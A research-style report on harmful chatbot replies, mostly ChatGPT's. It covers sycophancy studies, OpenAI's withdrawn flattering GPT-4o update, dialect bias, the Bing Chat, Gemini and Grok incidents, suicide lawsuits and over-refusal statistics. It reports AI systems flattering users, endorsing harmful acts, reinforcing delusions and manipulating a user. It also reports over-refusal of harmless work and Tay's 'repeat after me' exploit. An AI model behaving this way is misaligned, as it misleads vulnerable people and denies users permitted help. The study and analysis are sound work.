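ChatGPT could also get a poor rating without agreeing with a delusion, because a good reply should recognise the problem, avoid reinforcing it, treat it as urgent and point to help. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the researchers hope to assess these parts separately in future. For now, a kind reply that didn't mention a doctor may be in the same category as one that partly agreed that the clone was real.

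Jutla thinks the study may underestimate the danger, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations and the researchers sent only single messages. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested longer ones by giving five models the same increasingly delusional conversation. Human raters then coded the models' replies for risk and safety at the start, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worst, as 404 Media reports, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. The central delusion was that reality is a computer simulation, so the results may not apply to other delusions, such as a belief that the neighbours are poisoning the water. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since built a test, DelusionEval, from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm.

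### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people are at risk. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimates on 27 October 2025, so they can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
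| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers could count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its detection methods produce false alarms and that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot.

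Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If ChatGPT gave one seriously bad reply to 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal intent each week, 12,000 people a week would receive one. At a rate of 0.1%, the number would be 1,200, or 600 if half of the 1.2 million were false alarms. Nobody has published the true rate, and OpenAI's mental-health benchmarks don't measure it because they are deliberately difficult.

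OpenAI published the estimates together with changes to ChatGPT. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain the default model, and estimated that the new version of GPT-5 fell short of the company's rules 65% to 80% less often in sensitive conversations than the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% fewer undesired replies in conversations about mental health, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is quite uncertain what counts as an undesired reply.

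Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they tested GPT-5 in August, before OpenAI retrained it. Their results therefore don't contradict these improvements, and are a poor guide to ChatGPT even a few months later.

OpenAI also changed the system around the model. In September 2025, it began testing a router that could send individual messages on emotional subjects to a more careful model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later, OpenAI added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT detect risks that become clear only over time. The summaries focus on self-harm and harm to others, so they may do little for someone whose delusion involves neither.

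### Approval of bad conduct

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have everyday problems rather than a crisis. They may have quarrelled with a sister or kept a friend waiting out of spite, and they want to know if they were wrong. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. They sorted the replies with a language model that they had validated against human ratings.

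| Material | Items | Human approval | Average model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forgery | 6,560 | No human figure | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, and therefore a difference in percentage points, because no percentage increase can turn 0% into 51%. If so, the models approved in about 87% of the general requests where they took a clear position, compared with 39% for humans. That would be more than twice as often, so the headline would understate the result.

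The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. This understates how sycophantic individual people would look by this measure, since any one reader would sometimes disagree with the majority. The researchers report that their result held up with other baselines.

The rates also leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved explicitly. For the harmful acts, the typical model's 47% approval rate is based on only 1,432 of 6,560 replies, which would be approval of about 10% of all the statements. Endorsing one harmful act in ten is still bad advice, but it is much less frequent than endorsing almost half. In the earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also say that their human answers, from Reddit and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms.

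In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues then measured how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read either an approving or a critical reply. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

Participants who got approval felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. The effect in live chats was modest, with willingness to make amends about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked only about intentions, so the effect on actual apologies is unknown. Every group received advice, so some of the gap may come from the critical model making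 people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like reply had no clearly different effect from a neutral, machine-like one. The approval changed people's minds, so a filter or retraining that only adjusted ChatGPT's tone would probably not help.

Newer versions have the same weakness, at least in the app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3 and three competitors through both their public apps and their developer interfaces. They used 1,000 Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster. GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's version of events. For another 1,000 disputes, they told the story once from each side and asked for a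 one-word verdict, counting it as a failure if a model cleared both people.

Averaged over the four measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the app and 63.6% through the developer interface. These averages include some behaviour that a good friend might show, such as acknowledging hurt feelings. Its replies to the two-sided disputes are harder to excuse, because a model that tells each person they did nothing wrong contradicts itself, whatever the Reddit community thought. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface.

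Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. Instructions to be warm and supportive are one possibility, but DeepSeek cleared both sides much less often in its app (43%) than through its developer interface (82.3%). For ChatGPT, the result suggests that tests through the developer interface, which include most of the academic experiments, may make it look less sycophantic than the product people use.

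### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT so flattering that it had to undo the change within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing on 25 April, also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

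OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its tests that summer, so the withdrawn update can't explain its results.

The company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The problem probably extends beyond this signal, because *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the measures Klem and Peters used, found that collections of human preferences used to train chatbots also implicitly reward sycophantic replies.

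OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest why such a trial would mislead. Their participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that asks people which version they prefer will tend to pick the one that flatters them.

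OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also said it would change its use of feedback so that it favoured users' long-term satisfaction. The results for ChatGPT-5.3 a year later suggest that removing one extreme version was much easier than removing sycophancy itself.

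### Prejudice about dialects and names

A reply can also be unethical because ChatGPT would have given another user a better one. This is usually impossible to see in a single reply, so researchers change one detail about the user and compare the replies.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some with the same meaning, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard American English. In imaginary murder cases,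 they chose the death penalty for about 28% of the first group and 23% of the second.

When asked openly about Black people, the newer models answered far more favourably. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had hidden the prejudice without removing it. The test was unrealistic, since courts do not try people on the evidence of a tweet, and forcing a model to choose a verdict may produce a bias it would not show in a normal answer. ChatGPT also no longer runs on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

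*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is closer to ordinary use. The researchers sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English, then had native speakers rate the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other varieties rated 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. GPT-4's replies were warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5's but contained 18% more stereotyping.

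The problem persists in later models and also occurs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Unlike in the American study, naming the dialect increased the bias more than writing in it did.

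In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's replies stereotype users based on their names, which it may know because users mention them or the memory feature stores them. The researchers took real requests, changed the name attached to them, and had GPT-4o judge whether the differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype about gender or race. Overall, GPT-4o found such a stereotype in fewer than one case in a thousand. The rate reached about 1% for some kinds of task in older models, and open-ended requests such as writing a story were the most affected.

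The rate is low, and because it comes from real requests, it is more relevant to ChatGPT's users than results from an imaginary trial. But it depends on one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judging others. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial and ethnic ones, so the figures for race are less reliable. The test also varied names but not dialect, and a name is a weaker clue than a whole message in dialect.

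In one of OpenAI's examples, users asked GPT-3.5 for five simple "ECE" projects. A user called Jessica got ideas for early childhood education, and one called William got ideas for electrical and computer engineering. Both replies were courteous and useful, so neither user would have had reason to complain.

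## Incidents reported by users, the press and the courts

Some bad replies become public when a user posts a screenshot, a reporter investigates or a family goes to court. A single well-documented case proves that a chatbot can produce a certain kind of reply, and the company's investigation sometimes explains why. But cases can't show how common such replies are, because few people report the conversations that went well. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very rare kind of insult could appear in thousands of screenshots.

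### Tay, Bing Chat, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot was meant to write like a 19-year-old American and learn from the people who talked to it. Users deliberately fed it racist and sexist phrases, and some used its "repeat after me" function to make it post whatever they typed. Tay soon posted messages denying the Holocaust and calling for genocide. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, deleted the posts and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. A week later it switched Tay back on by accident, then shut it down for good. Much of the Tay affair falls outside ordinary conversation, because posts dictated by users are weak evidence of how the chatbot would reply to someone who wasn't provoking it.

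Bing Chat is more closely related to ChatGPT because it ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users in February 2023. When one of them asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet. After he corrected it, the chatbot called him rude and asked for an apology. Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its hidden wishes. It wrote that it loved him, urged him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject after he tried to change it.

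Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the questions. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions, and later raised the limit in stages. The explanation fits the *Avatar* quarrel, in which the user only wanted to find a cinema, less well than Roose's conversation, which was very long and which he had deliberately steered toward strange topics.

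In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults. After a series of ordinary questions, Gemini produced a message that called him a burden on society and told him to die. He had not asked for such a reply anywhere in the visible conversation. The whole exchange had a public link, so other people could check what he had typed.

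Google called the reply nonsensical, although the message was fluent and its meaning was clear. The company also said that the reply broke its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. Google did not publish a cause or say what it had changed, so the case shows that such a reply can happen but provides little evidence of why.

xAI gave a much fuller account of Grok's antisemitic posts. People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025 it answered some of them with praise for Hitler and attacks on people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the system around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI reported that these lines had led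 Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. It removed them and published the new system prompt.

This is the best established of the four causes because xAI identified specific lines of text and said it had run experiments to find them, though this is still the company's own account. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since a model must already be able to write antisemitic text for a system prompt to bring it out.

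### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began to notice unrequested swearing in its replies. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes chatting with it about the television series *Jujutsu Kaisen* and complaining about some of the characters. He had written nothing stronger than "God damn" when ChatGPT used the f-word to stress how awful one character's behaviour was. Barlow's colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

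Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* repeats more examples from Business Insider. In one recipe, ChatGPT included an expletive in the quantity of thinly sliced green onions. In another reply, it swore while discussing an outage at GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing code. Alexis Boger, who uses ChatGPT for work and recipe ideas, got a mildly rude description of the size of some kolaches (filled pastries). She found the swearing a bit excessive at first, but then it seemed to tail off.

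In these examples, ChatGPT swore about onions, pastries, a computer fault and a fictional character, but did not insult the user. Under this report's definitions, profanity without an insult is toxic only if it is likely to offend someone or drive them out of the conversation. Barlow preferred the new style, and an Australian user told Business Insider that it made conversations feel much more natural, so the replies were not toxic for them. The same recipe could easily offend somebody who never swears, or embarrass a teacher who had put it on a classroom screen. None of the replies was unethical, because the swearing didn't harm anyone or treat them unfairly.

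The usual tools would give different results for this episode. Detoxify might show a sharp rise in toxicity in August, while OpenAI's Moderation service might show no change. OpenAI's published safety tests would probably have missed the habit too.

### What might have caused the swearing

Jordan News reports that, according to Business Insider, the surge in swearing roughly coincided with the move of ChatGPT's free users to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August. OpenAI declined to comment, so it has not confirmed that the new model was responsible.

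Given the timing, the new models are the most obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also announced unlimited text chats for free users. If people had more conversations, they would have seen more swearing even if each reply was no more likely to contain any. ChatGPT already swore occasionally before August, and once a few screenshots had spread, other users would have been more likely to notice swearing and post screenshots of their own.

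Comparing the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 would help to separate these possibilities. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions after the ordinary chatbot changed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). If the August versions swore more when given the same casual conversations and system prompt, the cause would lie in the model. If they didn't, the model's instructions or the number of conversations would be better explanations.

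Barlow thought ChatGPT had matched his tone, and he connected this with an update to OpenAI's Model Spec that week. Under the Spec, the model should avoid swearing by default, but this is a guideline that the context or a user's history can override without an explicit request, as in the earlier case of the realistic pirate.

However, the update is a poor explanation for a change in August, because OpenAI's February 2025 rules already contained the guideline, the pirate example and the same list of things that could override the guideline. OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 update mentions teenagers, false premises and a new section on the model's capabilities and limits, but not profanity. It also dates the update to 18 August, 12 days after the new models arrived. The rules explain why ChatGPT is allowed to swear in a casual chat, but not why it would have started swearing more often that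 month.

Tone-matching could still partly explain the swearing. Boger told Business Insider that ChatGPT had started mirroring her own swearing. But Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* quotes a Reddit user who rejected this explanation because they had never sworn at ChatGPT, and who thought the model was trying to sound more human. Another user suggested that it had learned the habit from Reddit. That is possible, but ChatGPT's older models also learned from web text.

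ChatGPT could still have been mirroring the tone of the user who never swore. Barlow had not used the f-word either, but he was writing informally and had strong feelings about the characters, and a model could add a swear word to match a casual tone. OpenAI wanted this sort of adaptation, and its January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt aimed to make the model better at matching its tone to the context. That change came seven months before the August reports, so it does not explain them by itself.

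Newer models may also swear more in general. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched for swearing in the reasoning and messages from 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models. Fourteen of the models swore, all of them released on or after 16 July 2026. Of the 44 models released earlier, 21 produced enough reasoning for a useful search, and none of those 21 swore in 38,080 attempts. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its attempts.

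This matches the timing of ChatGPT's change but little else about it. None of the 14 models came from OpenAI, and most of the swearing was in working notes on tasks that had gone badly. TechSpot reports that attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that training on harder tasks leads models into more dead ends, where the frustrated language in their training text resurfaces. That explanation seems unlikely to apply to a conversation about slicing onions.

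OpenAI's models are not on the list, but this is weak evidence either way because OpenAI hides most of the models' reasoning. TechSpot also describes an earlier case of chatbot profanity, a bug report from December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude swore at a broken coding challenge and gave up.

The most plausible explanation is that the August models adapted more readily to an informal tone, but the only evidence is a few anecdotes and matching dates. OpenAI could use its records to test this by comparing how often ChatGPT swears in replies to people who swear, people who don't, and people whose first message is casual. It used a similar comparison, between replies with and without a particular personality, to trace the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

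### The Raine lawsuit

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern much more serious harm, and in most of them ChatGPT's language was friendly. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April.

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about wanting to die. According to their complaint, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and offered to help him write a suicide note. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI did not step in.

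In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam's death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It also argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bypassing its safeguards. The Raines respond that ChatGPT itself had suggested a way to bypass the safeguards.

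Some of these claims are compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended a crisis line a hundred times and still written something dangerous at other times. A few quotations from the complaint don't show how typical such replies were. The full transcripts should settle much of the argument over what ChatGPT wrote. It is harder to determine whether its replies caused Adam's death, because transcripts can't show what he would have done without those replies.

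On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The statement was about ChatGPT in general, and the company did not accept responsibility for Adam's death. The statement gives the family's case some support, because OpenAI conceded that the kind of weakness they describe existed.

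OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. According to OpenAI's release notes, it updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognise signs of distress more accurately. On 27 October it added rules against language that could isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These changes are not an admission that OpenAI was legally at fault for the earlier versions.

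### Later lawsuits and what courts have decided

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November 2025, all in California and about GPT-4o. Four concerned people who died by suicide, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had given them delusions or caused other psychological harm. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support.

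In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. If the allegation is true, an unethical reply can endanger someone outside the conversation.

Plaintiffs continued to file new cases through 2026:

- In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide, as reported in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).
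- Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a July report of a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide.
- On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the announcement also alleges harm to users' mental health.

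Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI over a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule and effectively practised medicine without a licence.

These are all allegations. A complaint gives one side's account, and the other side then answers it. The claims that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages and that ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times come from such filings, and neither is a court finding.

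A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, another chatbot, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. That ruling wasn't a finding about the facts, because at that stage the judge had to assume that her account was true and decide whether it could amount to a legal wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the account was accurate.

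The number of lawsuits is also a bad measure of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. On the other hand, most bereaved families never read the chats, and few of those who do will sue. The number of deaths ChatGPT contributed to could therefore be much higher or lower than the number of lawsuits.

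### What incident databases record

Databases of reported AI failures make individual cases easier to find, but they don't show how often such failures occur. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor based on news coverage. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly do so.

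One entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds*, concerns the Lancaster experiment with parking disputes. No user had complained and no one had suffered harm, so the monitor classed the study as a hazard. The entry's explanation, marked as AI-generated, makes clear that the evidence came from an experiment. But the entry lists "psychological" under types of harm and "consumers" under the people affected, so someone who searched only those fields could easily count it as a case of a chatbot hurting its users.

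The title is also misleading, because ChatGPT was generally less rude than the people whose lines it was predicting. An AI-written summary of a news story about a paper can easily introduce such mistakes, so anyone using the entry should check the original study.

Counts from such a database also depend on what journalists find interesting. ChatGPT swearing about green onions makes a good story, but a slightly worse answer to someone who writes in a dialect will probably never reach a newspaper. A rise in entries from one year to the next could mean that chatbots had become more toxic, that more people were using them, or that more reporters were writing about them.

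## The debate over releasing such systems to the public

People disagree about how many toxic or unethical replies are tolerable from ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, and about how much harmless use is worth giving up to prevent them.

### Children and people in distress

Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, considers even the version of ChatGPT designed for teenagers too dangerous. OpenAI launched that version on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system automatically switches users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

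People who want to keep such a product from children usually argue that children are worse than adults at recognising bad advice, and that a chatbot gives it in private, where no parent or teacher can correct it. Some of the possible harm is also permanent. On this view, a low failure rate isn't good enough, and the company should have to show that the product is safe before children use it. Much the same argument applies to adults in a crisis, whom the company often can't identify in advance.

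The best argument against a ban is that a 14-year-old who can't use ChatGPT may turn to a chatbot with fewer protections or tell nobody about their problems, and some conversations with ChatGPT presumably help. This is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse particular faults, because OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from giving starvation diets to teenagers without banning them from using it.

*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) uses the teenage version of ChatGPT to argue that OpenAI is failing adults. The teenage version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also avoids romantic language. Elgan calls these limits an admission that OpenAI could switch off harmful features for everyone but leaves them on because they make money.

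The teenage version shows that these features are design choices. That doesn't mean adults should have all the same restrictions, since some limit graphic material that a crime novelist might need. Elgan's argument about pretended affection is stronger, because an adult who never asked for it would lose nothing if it stopped. The claim about OpenAI's motive is harder to check.

### Prejudice repeated at scale

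In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that models trained on web text absorb the views of the people who write most of it. They also argued that readers may take the models' output seriously because it is fluent.

Widespread use makes this worse. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced recruiter can try another firm. But if a thousand firms use the same model to sort application letters, it could rank the same person at the bottom every time. The applicant would probably never find out, because the prejudice researchers have found in such models is mostly expressed in polite language.

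Defenders can answer that people are prejudiced too, and that one model is easier to test than a thousand recruiters. A researcher can send it the same letter under a hundred different names, and the developer can correct the fault for everyone at once. This is an advantage only if somebody tests for the right thing. In the dialect study described earlier, researchers would have missed the newer models' prejudice if they had only asked openly about race.

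### Words put in the mouths of real people

Deshpande and colleagues warned that the abuse ChatGPT invented for real public figures in their test could be defamatory. A false statement is defamatory if it damages somebody's reputation, and an invented quotation can do this if readers believe it.

Once someone copies an invented quotation into a post without saying where it came from, other readers have no way to tell that it is fiction. The user knows it is invented, and satirists have written speeches for politicians for centuries, but that defense holds only while the text stays in the conversation.

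Defamation law would help only some of the people in the test. Richard Nixon and Nelson Mandela are dead, and American and English law do not allow defamation claims over statements about the dead. A living public figure who sues in the United States has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. False claims that a chatbot makes in its own voice, such as an invented criminal record, are a more serious problem because the user hasn't asked for fiction and may believe them.

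### Whether abuse becomes normal

In 2019, UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report named after a reply that Apple's assistant Siri gave to a sexual insult. It warned that female-voiced assistants that answered abuse meekly or flirtatiously might teach people to expect the same from women.

One worry is that ChatGPT may teach users bad habits. They may come to see swearing and sneering as ordinary if the chatbot talks that way, or learn that abuse has no consequences if it patiently puts up with theirs. These problems call for opposite remedies, so a developer can't solve both by making the chatbot more polite. In the test by Guey and colleagues, GPT-5.5 never ended a conversation with an abusive user, but its successor sometimes did, which people worried about tolerating abuse would welcome.

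There is little evidence for either. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's approval made people less willing to apologise, but its tone made no clear difference. None of the experiments described so far followed users to see if they became ruder to other people. Sceptics can also point out that people hear far worse language in films and from each other. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a film's insults aren't addressed to the person watching.

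### Whether talking like a human means returning insults

Tantucci and Culpeper object on more fundamental grounds. They think that imitating people makes a chatbot tend to answer rudeness with rudeness, which conflicts with its safety training. They call this conflict the "AI moral dilemma" and consider it inescapable.

The argument is mistaken if it treats the pull to match rudeness as a requirement. Tantucci and Culpeper describe it as a general tendency, and accept that someone who is insulted may take the "moral high ground" instead. They say such restraint depends on the tendency, because people notice calm only when they expect retaliation. That may be right, but it makes restraint a normal part of human conversation. A nurse who speaks gently to a confused patient swearing at her sounds no less human. The linguists also note that rudeness is far from typical in daily life and that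 societies could hardly function if it were.

Whether the two aims conflict therefore depends on what "human-like" means. If it means writing the most likely next line of an argument, as ChatGPT was asked to do in the parking experiment, the chatbot has to be rude whenever the speakers are. The aims don't conflict if it means talking as a sensible person might. A model that has only been pretrained is closer to the first meaning, and OpenAI's later training aims for the second.

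People also have reasons to retaliate that a chatbot lacks. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* cites work by economists on people who will punish unkindness even when doing so leaves them worse off. Such punishment can discourage others from mistreating them. ChatGPT has no property to defend, and if a user remains abusive, it can decline to continue without insulting anyone.

Developers can also choose which human habits to copy, as OpenAI did in the teenage version.

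OpenAI wants ChatGPT to pick up a user's tone, so it has to train the model to match a joke or a relaxed style but not contempt. The parking disputes are some evidence that an older model was bad at avoiding contempt, at least when playing another person.

Tantucci and Culpeper's better argument is that people disagree about what counts as rude, both between and within cultures, so no single standard will suit everyone. OpenAI says much the same about its own rules, and concludes that it should publish them so that people can object. The linguists also recommend open debate about the risks. The dilemma they describe is a good reason to make such choices in public, but it doesn't by itself show that companies should withdraw their chatbots.

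### What strict filters cost

Harmless requests often look like harmful ones. A history teacher may need wartime propaganda, and a newspaper's moderator may want help sorting hundreds of vile comments. About seven in ten of the English conversations that the tools flagged in WildChat were requests for fiction, so a filter that blocked everything the tools flagged would mainly affect people writing stories.

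Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model turns down a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it in 21 models that anyone can download, alongside the opposite failure:

over-refusal rate = refused harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = toxic prompts given an unsafe reply ÷ all toxic prompts

The table gives their results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test made up of requests that look more dangerous than they are and some toxic prompts for comparison.

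| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, those that refused more harmless requests did not tend to give fewer unsafe replies (the correlation was −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, and Qwen did well on both. A developer who makes a filter stricter will still usually block more harmless text along with the harmful text, but better training can reduce both kinds of mistake.

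Refusals also varied by group. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Llama 3 8B declined to answer one prompt expressing pride in being Jewish, in case its reply seemed discriminatory. The models were worse at rejecting attacks on disabled people. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose verdicts matched well on refusals but much less on what was unsafe, so the over-refusal figures are more reliable than the safety figures.

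None of these models runs ChatGPT, and most are small. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 5,914 harmless prompts from several over-refusal tests. The models scored almost perfectly on the older tests, so these no longer reveal much about new models. On one harder set, most of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a separate filter run by Anthropic. A test with such filters switched off would miss those refusals, although the user gets no answer whether the model or the filter refuses.

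Companies still accept a lot of over-refusal on subjects they consider dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless biology questions. A developer can reasonably accept some needless refusals about suicide methods to prevent one deadly answer, but it makes much less sense to refuse dozens of novelists to keep one swear word out of a story.

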